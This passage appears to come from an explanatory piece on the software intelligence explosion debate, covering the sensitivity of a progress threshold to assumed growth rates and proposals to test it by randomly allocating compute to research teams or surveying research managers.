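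The threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both grown about threefold a year. If effort had instead grown about ninefold a year, each point would need to add about 30%.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a direct test, in which an AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
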